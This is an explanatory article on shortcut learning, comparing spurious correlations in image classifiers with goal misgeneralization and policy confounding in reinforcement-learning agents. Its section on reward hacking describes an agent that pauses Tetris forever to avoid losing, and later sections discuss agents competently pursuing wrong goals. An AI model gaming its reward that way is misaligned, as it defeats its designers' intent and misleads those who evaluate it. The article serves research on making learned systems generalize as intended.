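# Spurious correlations in reinforcement-learned policies, compared with those in classifiers

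## Spurious correlations, and how classifiers and policies are trained

Machine-learning systems often solve their training problem in a way their designers did not intend, by relying on an input feature that correlates with success in training. They then fail when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They have studied it mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and much less in policies, the rules by which a reinforcement-learning agent picks its actions.

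Classifiers and policies can both do well in training by responding to the place where a thing usually appears, even though their designers want them to respond to the thing itself. In Waterbirds, a standard test set for classifiers that label birds as waterbirds or landbirds, most photographs of waterbirds show water and most photographs of landbirds show land. A classifier can therefore score well by using the background and ignoring the bird. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with an agent trained to fetch a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the agent could collect it each time by running to the right.

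### What makes a correlation spurious

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a feature and success that isn't part of the task and may not hold when the system is used. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a link. The bird and the coin are core features, meaning that they determine the right answer or action. The water and the end of the level are spurious features, which only accompany the core features in training. Training data can contain a spurious correlation without the trained system learning a shortcut from it.

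Which features count as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify the bird photographs by habitat, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, but if only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and label would come from how the pictures were collected. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) adds a source outside this scheme, policy confounding, in which the agent's habit of following the same routes creates the correlation.

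Definitions differ on how strong a spurious correlation can be. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) require the spurious attribute to appear with more than one label in the training set, so at least some landbirds must appear over water. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This objection is especially relevant to the coin game, where the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. The narrower definition would exclude that correlation, so the wider one is better for comparing classifiers with policies.

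For a policy, the absence of a shortcut has a compact formal statement. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits a robot's observation into a core feature u, such as the shape and position of an object it should pick up, and a shortcut feature v, such as a background texture that always accompanied the object in training. An ideal policy then satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

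where a is the action. Once u is fixed, a change in v leaves the probabilities of the actions as they were. A policy with a shortcut violates the equation.

The violation may go unnoticed as long as u and v occur together. It shows only after a distribution shift (when the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the training inputs), and only if the shift breaks the link between u and v. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a clean way to test for this in robots that follow verbal instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with visual cue B. The test swaps the cues, and a robot that carries out task B when given instruction A and cue B has used the cue.

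An ordinary test set contains no examples that break the spurious correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one.

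### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Someone collects inputs x₁, …, xₙ and attaches the right answer yᵢ to each, and from then on the dataset stays as it is. The classifier f turns an input into a probability for every possible label, and a loss function ℓ measures how far those probabilities are from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. Training adjusts the weights of the network in small steps, over many passes through the same data, to bring down the average

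L(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimization trains a classifier to minimize its average loss on the training examples. As Ye and colleagues note, the procedure does not take the spurious attribute into account. The classifier can use any feature that lowers the average loss, and if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature, it tends to rely more on the spurious one.

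A classifier can be accurate using only the background. Suppose a set of 100 photographs contains 48 waterbirds over water, 47 landbirds over land, 2 waterbirds over land and 3 landbirds over water. A classifier that labels every bird over water a waterbird and every bird over land a landbird gets 95% right without using any feature of the birds.

Cross-entropy measures this more precisely. A classifier that gives each label a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. A classifier that gives a probability of 0.95 to whatever label the background suggests has an average loss of 0.20. Relying on the background alone therefore removes more than 70% of the loss, and about three-quarters of the remainder comes from the five photographs whose backgrounds suggest the wrong label. Further training can reduce that remainder by teaching the network to recognize birds, but the network can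 also memorize the five exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives this memorization as a reason why networks with very many parameters are especially prone to shortcuts.

The classifier will again score about 95% on a held-out test set from the same source. If it is then used where half the landbirds are on the shore and half the waterbirds are in fields, its accuracy drops to 50%. It was already getting all five exceptions wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter, applies a similar measure to agents. It measures reliance on the shortcut by the gap between worst-group risk and average risk, where risk is expected loss. With the error rate as the loss, the gap in the bird example is 1.00 − 0.05 =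 0.95.

### Training a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards rather than a list of right answers. It acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to receive more reward. In the coin game, the agent observes the pixels on the screen at every time step and chooses an action, such as running left or jumping. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, say 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else.

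The state is the full condition of the environment, including anything the screen doesn't show. A single observation can fit several states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could occur at many locations, each of which may require a different action. For simplicity, many textbooks assume that the observation reveals the state, and the formulas below do the same.

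The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return from time t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the overview's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting states, chance events in the environment and the agent's own random choices.

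The training objective for a policy is also an average, as it is for a classifier. Suppose the designers leave the coin at the right-hand end in 95 of 100 levels and put it elsewhere in the other five. A policy that always runs right, and misses the coin in those five levels, still collects 95% of the available reward if we ignore discounting.

Most methods also estimate how good a situation is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage,

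A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it, tells whether an action is better or worse than an average action of the policy in that state. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and right leads to an expected return of 0.8 and left to 0.4. The value of the fork is 0.6, the advantage of going right is +0.2, and the advantage of going left is −0.2. When a second network estimates such values alongside the policy, researchers call it the critic and the policy the actor.

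On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on data from the current policy. After each update, the algorithm discards that data and collects more with the new policy. Off-policy training also learns from data that earlier or other policies gathered. It typically stores this data in a replay buffer, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes as a fixed-size queue that eventually drops its oldest entries. Reusing data reduces how much the agent needs to interact with the environment.

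Most experiments on shortcuts in policies use one of three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it moves at random to try alternatives. Training pulls the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Q′ is an older copy of the network, used to keep the target steady. DQN trains on data from a replay buffer, so it is off-policy.

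Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and updating the policy in several passes over that batch. The updates make actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, from its value when the batch was collected. The advantage estimates usually rely on a learned value function.

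Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for language models, does not use that value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

That last step is a normalization, and most PPO code performs a similar one across each batch. After normalization, the size of an update depends on how an outcome compares with others in its group or batch, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the normalized values. If 19 of 20 answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, each successful answer gets an advantage of roughly +0.2 and the failed one roughly −4.3. If all 20 succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

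### Where the two set-ups differ

Jaeger and Geiger give evidence that the use of rewards does not explain the whole difference between classifiers and policies. They treated CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the image is the state, the ten labels are the actions, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. A network that learned Q-values from this fixed dataset reached 95.4% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

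They also work through the policy-gradient version, in which training maximizes the sum of π(a | s) weighted by reward. Since every wrong label earns zero reward, only the probabilities of the right labels remain in the sum. Replacing each probability with its logarithm does not change the optimum and gives the familiar cross-entropy loss. Seen this way, a classifier is a policy with single-step episodes and data that somebody else has collected and labelled. Dropping those restrictions introduces four differences that could affect shortcuts, and whether each makes them more or less likely is an empirical question.

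A classifier's predictions don't change the bird photographs it is trained on, but a policy's actions affect what data it collects. An agent that never turns left, for example, collects no evidence about what lies to the left. Jaeger and Geiger give the extreme example of a chess beginner that plays random moves against a grandmaster-level program. It practically always loses, so every game in its data has a reward of −1 and all moves look equally bad. Random exploration and deliberately varied starting points widen the range of data, but the policy's current behavior still strongly affects what it learns from.

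Rewards also carry less information than labels. A label gives the right answer and so rules out the others, whereas a reward only grades the action the agent took, and often grades a long series of actions at once. If a chess policy plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses, the simplest policy-gradient method makes the good opening moves less likely along with the blunder. Finding out which actions earned the return is the credit assignment problem, and advantage estimates are one attempt to ease it. The same difficulty can lead a policy to learn spurious features, because anything regularly present in successful episodes correlates with the reward, whether or not it contributed.

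An agent's decisions also affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph as it would have otherwise. Jaeger and Geiger describe the consequences for a driving system that learns by copying a human expert. The expert always stays near the middle of the lane, so the data contain no examples of recovery. When the system drifts a little, it sees views unlike any in its training, its next decisions get worse, and the errors compound. The usual remedy is to let the system drive during training, so that the data include its own mistakes and their consequences.

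Finally, the training data shift as the policy improves. Early in training, according to Jaeger and Geiger, a replay buffer holds mostly states near the start, and later it leans towards trajectories with high reward. On-policy methods replace their data after every round, so their data follow the policy even more closely. The 95 in 100 in the bird example was a fixed property of the dataset, but in reinforcement learning the corresponding share can rise or fall during training because of what the policy has learned.

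### Shortcuts and reward hacking

Exploiting loopholes in a badly designed reward, more commonly called reward hacking, is a different fault from the one in the coin game, but parts of the literature blur the two. Geirhos and colleagues include among their examples an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so as never to lose, and they speak of unexpected shortcuts in the reward function. Jaeger and Geiger likewise use "shortcut learning" for the exploitation of such loopholes.

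In the coin game, the designers rewarded the agent for fetching coins, which is what they wanted, but it learned the wrong rule. In Tetris, the reward itself is wrong, and an agent that pauses the game forever is doing what the reward favours. The two cases can be told apart by checking the reward when the behaviour goes wrong. If the coin is moved and the agent runs past it, the agent gets no reward, so the reward function registers the failure. Under the Tetris reward, the paused game still counts as a success. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as the competent pursuit of a goal other than the one the reward specified, and they include this check by requiring that the agent earn low reward in the new environment.

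The two failures also need different fixes. Training the coin agent on more varied levels, with the same reward, gives it an incentive to change its behaviour. The designers of the Tetris agent would have to rewrite the reward, because more varied games would only give the agent more opportunities to press pause.

A policy's behaviour alone may not show whether it is hacking its reward or has learned a shortcut. For example, a chess program might lose games because it captures every piece it can. If its designers added a bonus for captures to speed up learning, it is hacking the reward. If they rewarded only wins, and captures happened to correlate with winning against the weak opponents it met in training, it has learned a shortcut.

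## What is known about spurious correlations in classifiers

Researchers mostly study shortcuts in classifiers using datasets whose spurious feature they know in advance. They can then check how well a classifier does on examples where relying on that feature would give the wrong label. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2022. In 2025 and 2026, researchers revised some of the explanations and tried to reduce the labelling that the remedies need.

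### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which leaves enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

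The researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, weighted to match the proportions of the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The low accuracy on that group has little effect on the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

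Two other datasets showed the same gap. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

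### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues then changed what training minimizes. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ. In ordinary training, each group counts in proportion to its size. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead solves

min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

The inner maximum selects the group with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. This also protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because the average loss over a mixture of groups can't exceed the highest loss of any group in it.

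In the earlier example of 100 bird photographs, the classifier that relied on the background had a low average loss, but its loss on each of the five exceptions was 3.00. Group DRO counts only the worst group's loss, which is 3.00 here, so a classifier that ignores the photograph and has a loss of 0.69 on every image does better.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Whenever it draws an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until their losses fall.

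This objective did not work well by itself. A large network can bring its loss close to zero on every training example, including those in the worst group. With the usual training settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1% and raised it on Waterbirds only to 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% under group DRO and 21.3% under ordinary training, which now sacrificed accuracy on the small groups for average accuracy.

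Models still overfit small groups more than large ones, so the researchers added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

### Finding the exceptions without group labels

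Group DRO requires someone to label the background of every training image. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that does not need these labels. It first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of passes over the data and lists the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on the same data, with every listed example repeated many times. The method works if the first classifier learns early to rely on the background, so that its errors are mostly photographs with a misleading background. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the list, about 16 times their share of the training set.

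Liu and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of the three methods on four datasets. In the fourth, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
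| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Which images from a group were on the list made little difference. Replacing every image on the Waterbirds list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

The method still used some group labels, because the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%. But with only 119 labelled validation images, the method did as well as with the full validation set, and with half as many, its worst-group accuracy was still 76.0%.

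Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to do without these last labels. The procedure applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and records whether a fully trained classifier's predicted label changes. According to Kumar, the classifier handles images that fit the correlation with one shared rule, so its predictions for them are stable, but it has fitted the exceptions one by one, and those predictions flip far more often. Using the exceptions found this way to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels.

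Ordinary training on Waterbirds gives a baseline of 57.3% to 73.8% across the papers discussed here, depending on the training settings and how the researchers chose them. Gains over each paper's own baseline are therefore more informative than final scores when comparing methods from different papers.

### Why the easier feature often wins

Simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, is a common explanation for shortcuts. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature. One piece is enough if one class always has high values of the feature and the other low values, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

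They also built pictures with an easy top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder bottom half, a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to find the label. Four standard image networks reached perfect accuracy on these pictures. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the outputs no longer had any relation to the label. The photographs weren't too hard to learn, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone.

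In another experiment, Shah and colleagues created artificial data in which one easy feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy and several complex features could each predict it perfectly. The networks relied only on the easy feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the easy feature. Averaging the predictions of several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

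In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied when the preference arises during training. They trained networks on coloured handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label. The networks learned the colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later. Random noise in the images increased their reliance on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the label. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced that reliance.

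Their theory treats each training example as a player that pushes the network towards one of the two features. It predicts that training on the full dataset at every step leads the network to rely on the shortcut, while training on small random batches leads it to rely on the core feature. The proof makes the strong assumption that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. The prediction also seems hard to reconcile with the results on the digit-and-photograph pictures, where networks trained on random batches still ignored the photographs. One possible reason is that the digit indicated the correct label in every picture, so no example favoured the photograph.

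### The core feature is often in the network anyway

A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training networks on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy on test images with land and water backgrounds, and on similar images with a plain grey background.

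| Training images with a matching background | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Misleading backgrounds caused more errors when the correlation in training was stronger. The networks' ability to recognize the bird hardly changed, even in the one trained without any exceptions to the correlation. The network's score for each label was roughly the sum of its scores for the background and the bird, so an error could come from giving the background too much weight rather than from failing to recognize the bird.

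This suggested keeping the earlier layers unchanged and training a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Deep feature reweighting does this with a small set of images containing equal numbers from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it matches or outperforms the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks, with much less computation.

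Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, credit the method to both that earlier paper and the related *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to explain why retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, which would mean that retraining itself favours the core feature. They varied the size ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and the held-out data used for retraining, and kept the amount of data constant.

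Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, its results had a correlation above 0.9 with those of ordinary training on data with the same balance. Hill and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes without group labels came from balancing the groups indirectly. One such method gives more weight to images on which the first classifier did badly, much as Just Train Twice does. This conclusion is compatible with the 2022 result that networks learn the core feature, but the new last layer needs suitable data to use that feature.

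### Several environments in place of group labels

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019. The method needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. It aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs from one country and in 80% of those from another. The best classifier based on the background would be more confident in the first country than in the second, so no single background-based classifier is best in both. If the birds look the same everywhere, a classifier based on the bird can be best in both. Finding such a classifier this way requires a record of which country each photograph came from, but not a label identifying the background as spurious.

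The idea has done less well in practice. Two of its inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods they tested, including invariant risk minimization, on average across seven image datasets, each with several environments. Those environments differed in many ways besides a single spurious correlation, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit when the spurious correlation is the main thing that varies.

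### Five findings that may or may not hold for policies

These experiments support five general findings about classifiers. Each is specific enough that experiments on policies could contradict it.

1. Classifiers rely more on a spurious feature the more strongly it correlates with the label and the easier it is to learn. The evidence on ease comes mostly from artificial data. As Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out, researchers used such data because they had no general definition of a feature. Their own paper supplies one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Ease isn't the only factor either. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks sometimes prefer a spurious feature that is no easier to learn, and they also tend to do so when the core feature is the noisier of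 the two. The finding would be false of policies if, for example, the CoinRun agent relied no more on the end of the level when the coin was there in 99% of training levels than when it was there in 60%.

2. Classifiers usually learn the core feature as well, and a new last layer can recover it. The Waterbirds networks had a head start from ImageNet, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without one. They trained small networks on two-part pictures in which a digit in the top half was the spurious feature. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, though not when it showed a car or a truck. The finding would fail for a policy that had never needed to look for the coin and so had no usable representation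 of it.

3. A few counterexamples, given more weight, remove much of the reliance. In Waterbirds, 240 exceptions among 4,795 images were enough, at a cost of a few points of average accuracy. How training weights them matters, however. When Sagawa and colleagues simply drew equally from all groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 88.0%, but on MultiNLI it fell slightly below that of ordinary training, from 66.4% to 64.8%. Group DRO reached 77.7% there. If the training data contain no exceptions at all, there is nothing to give more weight to. For policies, the finding predicts that extra weight on a few levels with the coin elsewhere would noticeably change what the agent does.

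4. Accuracy per group measures the reliance, once researchers know the groups. The measure also picks up other difficulties, though. Even the network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only 91.9% on its worst group, and Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. Rare labels have an effect of their own: waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the errors that Just Train Twice collected as in the training set, although their background was helpful. In real datasets, the smallest groups may also contain too few examples for a precise estimate. For policies, the obvious counterpart is the return in each kind of level, but this could miss a shortcut if the agent happened to pick up the coin while running to the right.

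5. Without group labels or several environments, no method reliably tells the core feature from the spurious one. Photographs of landbirds on water that carry the label "landbird" can be informative exceptions in a task about birds or labelling errors in a task about habitats. Just Train Twice and Kumar's procedure give such photographs more weight, which helps in the first case and does harm in the second. The images and labels alone don't settle which case it is. Kumar's result shows that the first guess can work well on a benchmark where it is correct. Group labels need not be perfect, however. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, and group DRO still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. The finding would be false of policies if an agent could tell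 the two features apart through its own actions, for instance by going to the end of a level that has no coin there and receiving no reward.

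## Three views on whether the classifier findings apply to policies

Researchers disagree about how far the findings on classifiers apply to policies. Some treat shortcuts in policies as the same problem with a different kind of output. Others think the problem is worse in policies, because a policy influences its own training data and can competently pursue a wrong goal. A third view is that the problem is less severe in policies, because an agent can find out by acting that a correlation is false. Few of the papers discussed here set out to defend one of these positions, and several support more than one.

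### The problem is the same

A policy, like a classifier, is a function that does well on a limited set of training inputs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the digit-and-photograph pictures, build a general framework on this similarity in *Goal Misgeneralization*. If two settings of a network's weights do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, which one the network ends up with depends on chance and on its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some rules rather than others.

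This argument does not depend on rewards, and Shah and colleagues also apply it to image classifiers. In one of their examples, every training photograph of a wolf contained snow, and the classifier called any animal in snow a wolf. They interpret this as the classifier pursuing a wrong goal, detecting snow. In another example, a language model's prompt contained ten sample dialogues, each about an expression with two unknown variables. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, the model first asked for the value of 6.

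In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about what an agent sees. They write an observation as h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the underlying state and h combines the two parts. f(s) includes features such as the character and its enemies, which follow the same rules in every level, while g_θ(s) includes features such as the background, which depend on the level θ. A policy that relies on g_θ(s) has learned a shortcut.

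Their simplest case has a linear policy and an observation that contains the whole state twice, once in a code that all levels share and once in a code specific to the level. If the best action is Ps, where P is a fixed matrix, the policy can compute

a = αP·s_shared + (1 − α)P·s_level,

where s_shared and s_level are the states it reads from the two codes. With one training level, both readings equal s, so every value of α gives the same action and the same reward. In a new level the policy misreads the second code, and only α = 1 still works. Song and colleagues prove that in one-step episodes, gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the dependence on the level's own code. A one-step policy is as close to a classifier as a policy can be, so the proof alone doesn't settle what happens over many steps. But in their experiments on the full problem, performance in new levels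 was also worse than in training, and the gap grew as they added irrelevant dimensions to the observation.

Researchers found a less artificial case in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward by moving right. The timer and the background change as the agent advances, so both correlate with progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, could still reach the target reward in training. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised reward in new levels by about 10%.

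Langosco and colleagues liken goal misgeneralization to the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, since the learned goal, like the unreliable feature, works in training and fails elsewhere. If the two problems are similar enough, remedies for classifiers should also work for policies. Shah and colleagues recommend one such remedy, more diverse training data, but doubt that designers can anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity, since they often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

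This view's main weakness is that it takes the training data as given. The general framework defines a policy's dataset as the experience from which the algorithm computes its updates, but leaves out how the agent's behaviour shaped that experience.

### Policies are worse off

A policy can help create the correlations that mislead it, an effect called policy confounding. Once an agent settles on one route, its location may indicate what happened earlier in the episode, so it can ignore other information without losing reward. Suau and colleagues contrast this with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately put the correlations into the training levels.

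If spurious correlations often depend on the agent's own habits, careful design of the environment isn't enough to prevent them. Such a correlation can grow stronger as the policy approaches the optimum, unlike the fixed correlation in Waterbirds. So far Suau and colleagues have shown the effect only in small grid worlds, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings.

An agent can also cause the distribution shift that makes its shortcut fail. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes in a grid world where it collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. The environment's rules had not changed, but by destroying the monsters the agent had created a situation that was rare in training.

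A second argument concerns the kind of mistake a policy makes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent's capabilities (roughly, its grasp of how the environment works) from its goal (roughly, the reward it seeks), a distinction they consider hard to draw in supervised learning. An agent that keeps its capabilities but has the wrong goal can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

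Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose competence made the outcome worse. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe the losses. An agent that moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

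Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that measures that usually improve generalization could do nothing or even cause harm. They consider an agent that plans with one learned model that predicts the next state, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and another that predicts the reward, p(rₜ | sₜ). If the reward model is wrong, a better model of the environment lets the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome.

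This argument applies most clearly to agents that have a separate reward model. Most policies in the experiments on shortcuts are single networks that map observations to actions, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks plan towards goals that they represent internally. The behavioural definitions of a goal don't answer that question. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as goal-directed if its trajectories τ satisfy, on average,

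p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The left side is the probability of the trajectory under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of policies that don't optimize anything. A policy can meet this condition without representing a goal. Shah and colleagues explicitly don't require an internal representation, so they can attribute the goal of detecting snow to a classifier. An ordinary PPO policy may therefore differ from a classifier because its mistakes continue over many steps, rather than because it has a goal in any deeper sense.

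### Policies are better off

A classifier can't run an experiment to check whether the background determines the label, but an agent can sometimes do something similar by acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) develops this idea for behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a policy learns by copying an expert. In the paper's example, a cloned driver learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

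More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct this mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. In causal notation, the recordings show P(A | X), how likely the expert's action A is when someone observes X. The driver needs P(A | do(X)), how likely the action is when someone sets X. Switching the light on by hand would show that the expert doesn't brake in response. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner must identify the true causes of the expert's actions to get P(A | do(X)) right. They propose finding these causes by asking the expert about selected situations or by running policies that rely on different features and comparing their returns.

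An agent that learns from rewards should get some of this information anyway. If it waits for the brake light before braking, it crashes and loses reward, and training then makes that behaviour less likely. But the agent can only learn which of two features matters if its actions can produce one without the other. In CoinRun, if every training level has the coin at the right-hand end, the agent can never reach that end without finding a coin there. De Haan and colleagues also choose their interventions deliberately, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do. They point out that actions introduce new misleading correlations by affecting later observations.

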